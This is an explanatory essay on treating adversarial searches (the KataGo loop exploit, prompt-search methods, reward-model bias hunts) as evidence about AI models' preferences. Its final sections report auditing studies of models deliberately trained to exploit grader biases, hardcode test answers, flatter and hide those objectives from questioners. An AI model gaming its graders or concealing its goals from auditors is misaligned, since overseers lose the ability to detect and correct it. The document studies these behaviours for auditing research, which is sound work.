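# What automated attacks reveal about a model's preferences

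## How an attack can serve as a measurement

An adversarial search automatically looks for inputs that change what an AI system does. Security researchers run these searches to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but the results are also evidence about how the system makes decisions. If adding one sentence to a product page makes a shopping program buy that product, the program's choice depends in some way on that sentence. Researchers have collected this kind of evidence on game-playing programs, models that grade other models, chat assistants, and software that shops or screens job applicants for its users. The evidence always shows that a particular input works. It is harder to tell whether it also shows what the system prefers, or even values.

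### The Go program that miscounted loops

One of the clearest cases comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free program David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself and chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluation of the position with a search through possible continuations. Programmers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

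Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first version got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers closed this loophole with a hand-written rule, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the new adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

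The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. It wins by steering KataGo into building a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, then surrounding and capturing that group. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes one such game, in which KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% by move 9. The adversary began its encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the group with moves that a person with a few months' practice might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost.

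Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, offered a likely explanation. The network may judge a group's safety by something like moving along the stones in every direction and adding up liberties until the stones run out. On a loop the stones never run out, so the network counts the same liberties two, three or four times and judges a doomed group to be safe. Wu calls this an oversimplification, but it explains why the flaw survived. The rule works on more than 99.9% of the positions in natural games, so self-play put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. Wu had noticed a few years earlier that other Go programs also misjudged looped groups, but the adversary could produce such positions on demand.

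People could then use the flaw themselves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and, with no computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The adversary itself did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Humans who understood the idea did much better, beating both of those programs and several more. The underlying weakness was therefore common to many programs, even though the adversary's exact moves were suited to only one.

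KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from looped positions. This stopped the original adversary, but after more training Wang and colleagues had it winning 47% of 400 games against an updated KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- The first was KataGo's own remedy, applied for longer. A retrained adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.
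- The second alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender handled the attacks it had met in training, but a fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits its win rate dropped to 4%.
- The third replaced the type of neural network, on the theory that the old type looked too locally at the board. The new program, built on a vision transformer, lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary tuned against it.

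Most of the reliable attacks were again variations on the loop. Training on examples had taught the programs to handle those examples, but apparently not a general way of counting round a circle. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a hybrid network that significantly lowers the old adversary's success rate, but earlier defences also did well against old adversaries. The KataGo project has since released a transformer design, which the analysis service AI Sensei describes as significantly stronger in *Transformers are here*. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the flaw.

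### The parts of a study

Almost every study of this kind has the same five parts as the Go experiment. The target model is the one whose decisions the researchers want to measure. The searcher is the model or algorithm that looks for inputs that change those decisions. The other three parts are a score the searcher tries to raise, a set of inputs it may use, and a test on fresh data after the search ends.

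The choice of score determines what a search can reveal. The Go adversary was scored on winning. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) used a different score to attack a model that predicts moves in a board game. The attacker plays whichever legal move makes the model most likely to continue with an illegal one. A high score is evidence that the model has not fully learned the rules. The study also included an opponent that played random legal moves, which gives the model's error rate without a search.

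The limits on inputs matter just as much. In Go, the adversary could only play legal moves. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) searched for versions of a photograph that an AI system would choose over the original. The search could change features such as background, lighting and framing, but had to keep the product the same. Without that restriction, it could swap in a better product, and a higher score would not measure the effect of presentation.

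Retesting a successful edit on fresh data helps distinguish a real effect from luck. If a search tests 100 edits that have no effect, each in 20 comparisons, the chance that at least one wins 15 or more is about 88%. That edit's win rate of at least 75% would be noise, and in a second round of comparisons it would win about half. *BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for biases in models that grade answers, therefore discovers candidate biases in one phase and validates them in another.

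### Language models and their graders

Most targets in this field are language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions, so they train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

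The grader is often a reward model. To build one, developers show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and train a model to give the preferred answer the higher score. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read. Reward models usually start as ordinary language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models and found that they inherit leanings from the models they started as. A judge model, which needs less preparation, is a language model given written instructions to grade an answer or pick the better of two. In programming tasks, the grader may be a set of automatic tests.

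All of these graders make mistakes, and training can exploit those mistakes. Reward hacking means getting a high score from a grader without doing what its designers wanted it to reward. A student who pads essays because longer ones get better marks is doing the same thing. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that earlier work had found reward models favouring length, formatting, flattery and invented facts.

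Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak is therefore evidence about which features of a request affect the model's decision to refuse.

### Four ways to search

Gradient-guided search requires access to the target's internal weights. From these, researchers can calculate a gradient, which indicates the small change to the input that would raise the score fastest. Text changes by whole tokens, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses estimates to narrow the choice before computing exact scores. Its algorithm takes one position in the text, ranks every token in the vocabulary by its estimated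 effect on the score, computes the exact score for the best few, keeps the winner and moves to another position. The score combines how well a prompt and its reply match the behaviour the researchers are looking for with how likely the model is to give that reply. In one test on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they searched for French prompts that the model continued in English. Searches like this can find behaviour too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling, but the winning text is often close to gibberish, and it can be hard to tell which feature of it caused the behaviour.

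Evolutionary search needs no gradients. It keeps a population of candidates, scores them, drops the worst, and makes new ones by altering and combining the best. Neuroscientists use it as a measuring instrument. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a method that combines a genetic algorithm with an image generator to find pictures that make neurons in a macaque's visual cortex fire strongly. Such pictures have long served as clues to what a neuron detects, but they can be confusing. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a single neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The search alone does not identify what in those pictures drives the neuron.

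A language model can also run the search, by reading the results so far and proposing what to try next. In the photograph study, Cherep and colleagues had a model suggest an edit, an image generator carry it out, and a judge model compare the new picture with the old one. They discarded verdicts that flipped when the two pictures swapped places. The judge's comments fed into the next suggestion, and in one version the search stopped when the two best candidates won about equally often. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* applies the same idea to hypotheses, with the searcher writing candidate biases in plain English and refining them. Refining in evolutionary rounds worked better than drawing one large batch and keeping the best, so this method overlaps with the previous one. Readable candidates make it much easier to name what worked, but a language model will tend to propose ideas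 that come easily to language models and may miss stranger ones.

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train the searcher itself. The Go adversary was trained this way, and could then play new games without restarting its search. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write prompts that elicit a described behaviour from the target. Where the description was open-ended, a judge model decided whether the reply fitted. A searcher rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, so they added a reward for diversity, and another for fluency to keep the prompts readable. Both additions help with measurement because they give researchers a variety of readable, successful prompts to compare.

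### From choices to utilities

Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer what people prefer from what they choose, without relying on what people say. Cherep and colleagues apply the idea to AI systems, treating each choice between two edited pictures as a clue to a hidden ranking. To put numbers on the ranking they use a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a utility, written U, and assumes that

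P(a over b) = σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

P(a over b) is the choice probability, meaning how often the target picks a when the alternative is b. The function σ turns any gap in utility into a probability between 0 and 1, and a gap of zero gives 0.5.

Suppose a shopping program picks mug a over mug b in 75 trials out of 100, so the odds are 3 to 1. By the formula, the gap in utility is the natural logarithm of the odds, so U(a) − U(b) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The predictions depend only on gaps, so adding 10 to every utility would leave them unchanged. Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, using the model's score as U, so a single score means little without another to compare it with.

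The formula also makes testable predictions. If the program also picks b over a third mug, c, 75% of the time, the gap between a and c should be 2 × ln 3, or about 2.20. The program should then pick a over c 90% of the time. A measured rate of 60% would mean that no single scale of utility describes its choices.

The formula fails in an extreme way in Go, where the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. No set of scores, one per player, can reproduce this cycle. Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern because a program that was simply better at Go would also beat amateurs. Even where the formula fits well, a utility only summarises choices, and very different causes can produce the same choices.

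### Decision rules, preferences and values

Suppose a man always buys fair-trade coffee. He may simply be choosing the green packet, in which case he would buy ordinary coffee if the shop put it in green packets. He is then following a decision rule, a regularity that links a feature of the situation to his choice. If he picks fair-trade coffee whatever the packet's colour or place on the shelf, he has a preference, because his rule ranks the options and the ranking holds when irrelevant details change. If he also looks for fair-trade chocolate, pays extra for it, and walks to another shop when the first has run out, we can reasonably call this a value, a preference that holds across contexts and guides his own actions even when it takes extra money or effort.

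The same terms apply to models. KataGo's miscounting is a decision rule that treats a group of stones as safe if it forms a loop. Thousands of lost games established that the rule exists, but none suggest that KataGo prefers to have its loops captured. A judge model that ranks honest answers above flattering ones, whatever their order or format, prefers honesty in the answers it grades. Whether it also values honesty depends on whether it writes honest answers itself when flattery would earn a higher score.

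## What can be inferred from a successful manipulation

Suppose a search finds that adding the word "handmade" to a mug's product page makes a shopping program choose that mug more often. Concluding that the program values craftsmanship takes far more evidence than concluding that the word works on this page. The field has no standard scale for such claims, so the five levels below order the studies informally.

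| Level | Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The input works. | It succeeds on fresh samples more often than an unedited input does. |
| 2 | A feature that people can name causes the effect. | Counterfactual pairs, which differ as nearly as possible in that feature alone. |
| 3 | The effect holds in new contexts. | Tests with other products, wordings and tasks. |
| 4 | The target trades the feature off against other goods at a measurable rate. | Choices in which the feature and the other goods vary independently. |
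| 5 | The target values the feature. | Measurements made without attacks agree, and the feature guides the target's own actions. |

For the mug, level 1 requires only a second round of comparisons. At level 2, researchers have to rule out other explanations, such as the page being one word longer, so they might compare "handmade" with "stoneware". Level 3 requires testing scarves and chairs as well as mugs, and phrases such as "made by a potter". For level 5, researchers could ask the program to furnish a kitchen on a fixed budget, using unedited pages, and see whether it gives up anything to get handmade goods.

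Level 4 requires some arithmetic. Suppose the program picks the handmade mug 75% of the time when the prices are equal, and 60% of the time when the handmade mug costs $2 more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the utility gap is ln 3, or 1.10, in the first case and ln 1.5, or 0.41, in the second. The extra $2 therefore lowers the mug's utility by 0.69, and the word "handmade" is worth about $3.20. If the handmade mug cost that much more, the program should pick each mug half the time.

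A study does not have to test the levels in order. For example, researchers can measure an exchange rate for mugs without testing a scarf. KataGo's trouble with loops reaches level 3 but is a mistake, not a preference, so a reliable effect is not enough to tell the two apart.

### The same choices from opposite wants

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why an agent's preferences are hard to infer from its behaviour. It describes an agent by two parts. The reward function, R, scores how good each action is in each situation. The planner, p, turns those scores into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skill and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both parts from it.

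The mug experiment shows the difficulty. Call the mug labelled "handmade" A and the same mug without the label B. Two very different programs could produce the same choices:

| Prices | How often the program picks A | U(A) − U(B) in the first program | U(A) − U(B) in the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| A costs $2 more | 60% | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| B costs $2 more | 86% | 1.79 | −1.79 |

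The first program assigns higher utility to A and to low prices. It picks A with probability σ(U(A) − U(B)), as in the formula. The second program assigns higher utility to B and to high prices, but a sign error in its code makes it compare options backwards, so it picks A with probability σ(U(B) − U(A)). The two reversals cancel, and every number in the second column comes out the same. The researchers could not tell the programs apart by collecting more choices of this kind.

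Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. An observer who puts no limit on the kinds of mistake an agent might make can therefore attribute any preferences to it.

Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the second program, even though it looks contrived. To test this, the authors measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Reversing two signs adds almost nothing to that length, so simplicity cannot separate an explanation from its sign-reversed version. Two other strange explanations are also about as short as any: that the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does, or that it wants only to do exactly what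 it does.

A sensible explanation of human behaviour, by contrast, has to include which choices are mistakes and how large they are. In one known bias, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the sensible explanation longer than the strange ones. They offer this as a conjecture, and the argument may apply too broadly. A law that just lists every event would also "explain" the history of the universe, yet physicists do well by preferring simple laws. The basic problem remains, however, because the mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture.

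### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what an agent is likely to want, or about what counts as a reasonable way to pursue it. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. If the researchers assume that a shopping program would rather pay less, they can reject the second program in the table. People make the same kind of assumption when they treat KataGo's lost loops as mistakes, because its developers trained it to win at Go.

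One assumption may not be enough, because a third program could produce the same table as the other two. It could like low prices and factory-made mugs but have learned the wrong meaning of "handmade". The researchers can test for this with an intervention that replaces the word with photographs of a potter's workshop and a production line. A program that had only misunderstood the word should now choose the factory mug.

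Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much can be inferred from observation without such an intervention. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and both the AI and its observers know exactly how each affects patients' health and blood pressure. The question is what the AI would choose for patients also taking a drug that fixes blood pressure at the better level. Two different models of the disease fit all the existing data. Under one, the first treatment gives a good outcome for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the first does so for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI's best choice depends on which model it has learned, and observers cannot determine that from its past choices.

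The data still narrow the possible range of the AI's estimate of the second treatment's advantage, from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. In other cases the range excludes zero, and observers can then rule out a choice in a setting they have never tested. For level 3, this means that a result from one context sometimes limits what can happen in another, but often only a test in the new context can show what happens there.

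Testing in varied settings also helps observers infer rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, describes a 2022 proof about agents observed in several environments. If the consequences of actions differ enough between those environments, the inferred rewards carry over to new ones, even when more than one reward function still fits. But most such methods assume a known link between what an agent wants and what it does, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that they can be very brittle when that assumption is wrong. It proposes learning the link from behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known.

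Researchers can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the last two tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two aims are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call.

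If Alice were a computer program, reading its code could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. The signals inside a neural network are not labelled, so researchers must first establish what each one represents, as they have tried to do for the separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in chat models.

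### Why the winner of a search looks too good

These inferences assume that the researchers have measured the choices correctly. A search makes that harder because luck inflates the winning score, and the size of the error depends on how many candidates the search tries.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 features that have no effect on the target. Each measurement is then noise, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most measurements fall between −2 and 2, but the highest will be about 3.2 on average. This looks like strong evidence, because luck would produce a result this large only about once in 1,700 tries if the researchers had tested just that one feature. On fresh data, the same feature will average 0.

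The expected score of the best useless feature rises slowly with the size of the search, from about 1.5 for ten candidates to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.9 for ten thousand. A search that refines its candidates over many rounds may have scored thousands of them by the time it reports a shortlist of five, and the size of the search includes every candidate scored. Correcting for this takes little computation because only the winner needs a retest. Averaging 100 fresh measurements of it reduces the noise from 1 to 0.1.

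When the true effects are not all zero, the winner's measured effect shrinks on a retest but does not vanish. If the 1,000 true effects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise is the same as before, the winner's measured effect will be about 3.6, but its true effect will average about 0.7. In general, if the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of a true effect is the measurement multiplied by τ² / (τ² + 1), which is one fifth in this example.

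This selection error is one form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen when someone selects on a measure, M, to get more of a goal, G. In the regressional form, M equals G plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form to beat, because the shrinkage calculation above corrects for it.

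The extremal form is harder to correct. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for and read too low beyond that, so anyone who picks out the highest winds is using the gauge where it is least reliable. The Go adversary likewise won by leaving the range in which KataGo's counting rule works. A retest does not help, because the attack really does work. But its success does not show that the target treats ordinary inputs the same way, and researchers can check this only by testing some ordinary inputs.

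In the causal form, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything has changed only the measure. Similarly, if good products tend to have long descriptions, a shopping program may have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, and a seller can then get a product chosen by padding its description. A search would find that length works, and a counterfactual pair would confirm that length is the cause. But the program may prefer quality and be using length only as evidence of it. Researchers could test this by giving the program reliable quality ratings and checking whether the effect of length disappears.

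In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, another agent exploits the measure for its own goals. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Similarly, if a searcher is rewarded for successful attacks and a judge model decides what counts as a success, the searcher may learn to elicit replies that fool the judge. The study will then report a weakness in the judge as a weakness in the target. Having people check a sample of the successes guards against this.

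How much damage extra searching does depends on the size of the rarest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when large errors are common enough, pushing the measure higher can worsen results on the true goal. Otherwise it may stop helping. If a judge greatly overrates one input in 1,000, a search of ten candidates will almost always avoid such inputs and find something with a modest real effect. A search of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, which will win whatever its true effect. Retesting with the same judge would repeat the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) continues this line of work with formal definitions, on the grounds that the four-way classification did not fully formalise the problem.

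### Real features or accidents

An effect that survives a retest may still come from an oddity in one model's weights that has little to do with how the model makes ordinary decisions. Researchers have debated this most thoroughly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "dog" and "cat". An adversarial example is a picture with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer.

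Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these changes often exploit patterns that really do help to identify the picture. They define a feature as a function f that gives a number for each picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E means the average over all pictures. The feature is also robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ from an allowed set:

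E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. For example, a texture might distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs but be so faint that an attacker can reverse it without anyone noticing.

To show that classifiers rely on such features, the researchers altered each photograph in a training set until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels looked like mistakes, with dogs marked as cats. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. On a simplified version of the larger ImageNet collection, it scored 87.9%.

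Those scores came from pictures whose wrong labels were chosen at random. In a harder version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so learning from anything a person could see in the pictures would have led to wrong answers. The new classifiers still scored 43.7% and 64.4%. They could have learned to do this only from the invisible changes, which must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

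Several researchers published replies the same year. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the attack had also added faint traces of robust features to the random-label pictures. These traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% score. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the harder version rules out this explanation because its robust features point to the wrong label.

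Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result using unaltered photographs. A classifier trained only on mislabelled ones still did well on the original test. Wallace saw the earlier 2019 experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues thought this supported their view. If a model calls a horse on green grass a frog, its mistake shows that it associates green with frogs, and a second model can learn the same association. On either reading, a model's errors contain information about the features it uses.

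*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presented the most important challenge. Nakkiran searched for pictures that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same task. These pictures fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained classifier only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for pictures from a standard attack. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with the new pictures, the resulting classifier scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, so the changes contained almost nothing useful. Whether a search finds features or accidents therefore depends on the search method. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds exist. They had meant to claim only that fixing the accidents would not make adversarial examples go away.

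In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure this. They retrained the target four times from different random starting points and compared the four copies' answers to each picture before and after the attack. If the answers change about as much as they would between real pictures of the two classes, the attack has exploited a feature that all the copies learned. If they hardly change, it has exploited a quirk of one copy. They expect many attacks to fall somewhere in between. The method assumes that retrained copies learn much the same features.

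Accidents were common when the changes to the picture were small. When the attack could alter each pixel by at most 3 steps on a 255-step scale, the copies' answers barely changed for 39.6% of successful attacks. At 8 steps, the figure was 0.2%. Crawford and colleagues also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the attacked pictures. Pictures from a standard attack kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those built to fool only one model did so 3.9% of the time. Accidents therefore tend to be fragile, so when retraining the target is impractical, as with a large language model, researchers can run a simpler test by rewording the successful input or changing its layout and seeing whether it still works.

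An attack that fails on other models may still have found something important. A developer might train one shopping program to strongly prefer the developer's own brand, and an attack that exploited this preference would fail on a competitor's program. Crawford and colleagues' copies all had the same training, so they would share such a preference. Success on other models also depends on what researchers try to transfer. In Go, the idea behind the attack carried over to other programs much better than the exact moves did.

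### What the rules of the search leave out

The limits on allowed inputs affect the result as much as the search method does. In prompt search, the most common limit is fluency. To avoid gibberish, researchers subtract a penalty for unnatural text:

score = effect on the target − λ × surprise.

Surprise is the average of −ln P over the tokens in the prompt, where P is the probability a language model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. The researchers choose λ, the weight of the penalty.

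The choice of λ, the weight on surprise, can decide what researchers find. Suppose a gibberish prompt has an effect of 5 and a surprise of 9, while a plain English sentence has an effect of 3 and a surprise of 3. With λ at 0.1, the gibberish scores higher, 4.1 to 2.7. With λ at 0.5, the sentence scores higher, 1.5 to 0.5. Researchers using the lower value would report that the target responds to meaningless strings, while those using the higher value would report that the same target responds to a readable claim. Running the search at several values of λ shows how much of the effect is lost as the text becomes more natural.

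Fluent prompts are easier to interpret, and they resemble what a real seller or job applicant might write. But fluency is only a rough stand-in for realism, since a fluent sentence can describe an impossible product. A language model may also give high probability to odd word fragments at the start of a text, which a search will exploit. A strict fluency requirement can also hide real weaknesses, such as a reaction to a rare name or a misspelling.

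Limits on how a search may edit a picture similarly restrict what it can reveal. A search that may change only a few pixels by tiny amounts cannot reveal that a program favors warm lighting. A search that may change the lighting but not the product can reveal this, but it cannot measure how much lighting affects the program's choice compared with a better product.

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Cherep and colleagues point out that when a search over edited photographs stalls, this shows only that the target model is roughly indifferent among the edits the search tends to produce. The model might still strongly prefer a very different picture. The first Go adversary's failure after the researchers closed the loophole it exploited was even more misleading, because a newly trained adversary still beat KataGo almost every time.

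How strongly a failed search counts against a preference depends on how often the search would have found that preference if it existed. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that a target has some preference, and their search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds such preferences 90% of the time, a failure should lower their estimate to about 9%. If it finds them only 30% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 41%. Researchers studying ordinary models can rarely tell which case applies, because nobody knows what preferences there were to find. They can measure the success rate by training a known preference into a model and checking whether the search finds it.

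## Tests on models with preferences planted on purpose

Planting a preference in a model lets researchers check whether a search's findings are correct. They give the model to a searcher that does not know what they planted, then compare its report with the planted preference. They can also run the search on a model with nothing planted to measure how often it produces false positives.

Safety researchers call models with planted behaviour "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments. The searcher is usually an auditor, a person or AI agent that questions the target, sometimes inspects its internals, and then describes what the experimenters planted. Researchers have also planted biases in reward models and rubric-based graders for such tests, but the tests below use chat models.

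### A model trained to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. The second taught it to exploit most of these biases, using example answers and reinforcement learning. The third taught it to resist questions meant to expose its objective. This last stage was consistent with one of the 52 biases, that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's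 behaviour.

The training might have taught the model several dozen separate habits instead of one objective. To check, the experimenters left five biases out of the second stage, so the model had only read about them. In the replication, which used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, second-stage training made the model exploit those five more often too. Separate habits would not explain this, so the result is evidence at level 3 (the effect holds in new contexts).

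Four teams then audited the original model without knowing its objective, using conversations, analysis of the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Outsiders rarely have such data, so the result shows more about what developers can find in their own models than about what a search over inputs can find.

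*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same task to an AI agent, which solved it in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Success again depended mainly on searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals. The researchers had used this task to develop the agent, so its success rate on a new target might be lower.

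Small changes in training can make the same objective harder to find. Marks and colleagues sometimes had their model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, suspecting that it had learned secrecy only as the assistant. These messages revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a text about the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their version of the model to conceal its objective, and then got almost nothing from either technique.

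### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Testing auditing tools on one model cannot show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with certain topics or users. One model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company. Several behaviours, such as inventing citations, are more bad habits than preferences. The closest to a value is a strong concern for animal welfare, which leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals.

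Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which researchers had observed the behaviour. Many models then described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. A milder method used only examples of good concealment, while a stronger one also penalised confessions. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, the models trained on documents confessed more than 50% of the time before this training and less than 2% of the time after the stronger method.

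The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
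|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of replies that the target must continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, one input at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of the target's conversations with Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
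| Replies produced while pushing the target's internal signals towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send inputs to the target and read its outputs. They did well largely because a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, and many of the behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. When agents had to write their own texts for the target to continue, they never used the tool in two thirds of runs. In one case, having the target write user messages produced imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the model's favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the favouritism with chat alone.

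The agent often failed to use good evidence from tools for looking inside the target. One such tool, a sparse autoencoder, splits a model's internal signals into features that people can label. On a model that cheats at programming by hardcoding the answers to tests, it turned up features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The honesty tool made the agent's work harder because it led targets to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. These are partly failures of the auditor, so the tools might rank differently with a stronger agent.

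Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. With the milder concealment training, agents using chat alone succeeded about 40% of the time on document-trained models and 34% on demonstration-trained ones. The gap was much wider with the best tool, which found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the same document-trained models but brought only modest gains on demonstration-trained ones. A model trained on descriptions of its behaviour has learned to produce such descriptions, so a tool can draw them out by having the model continue a document. With a demonstration-trained model, the auditor has to see the behaviour and work out the rule, because the training taught only the behaviour itself. Average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% on document-trained models with the milder concealment training to 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with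 the stronger kind.

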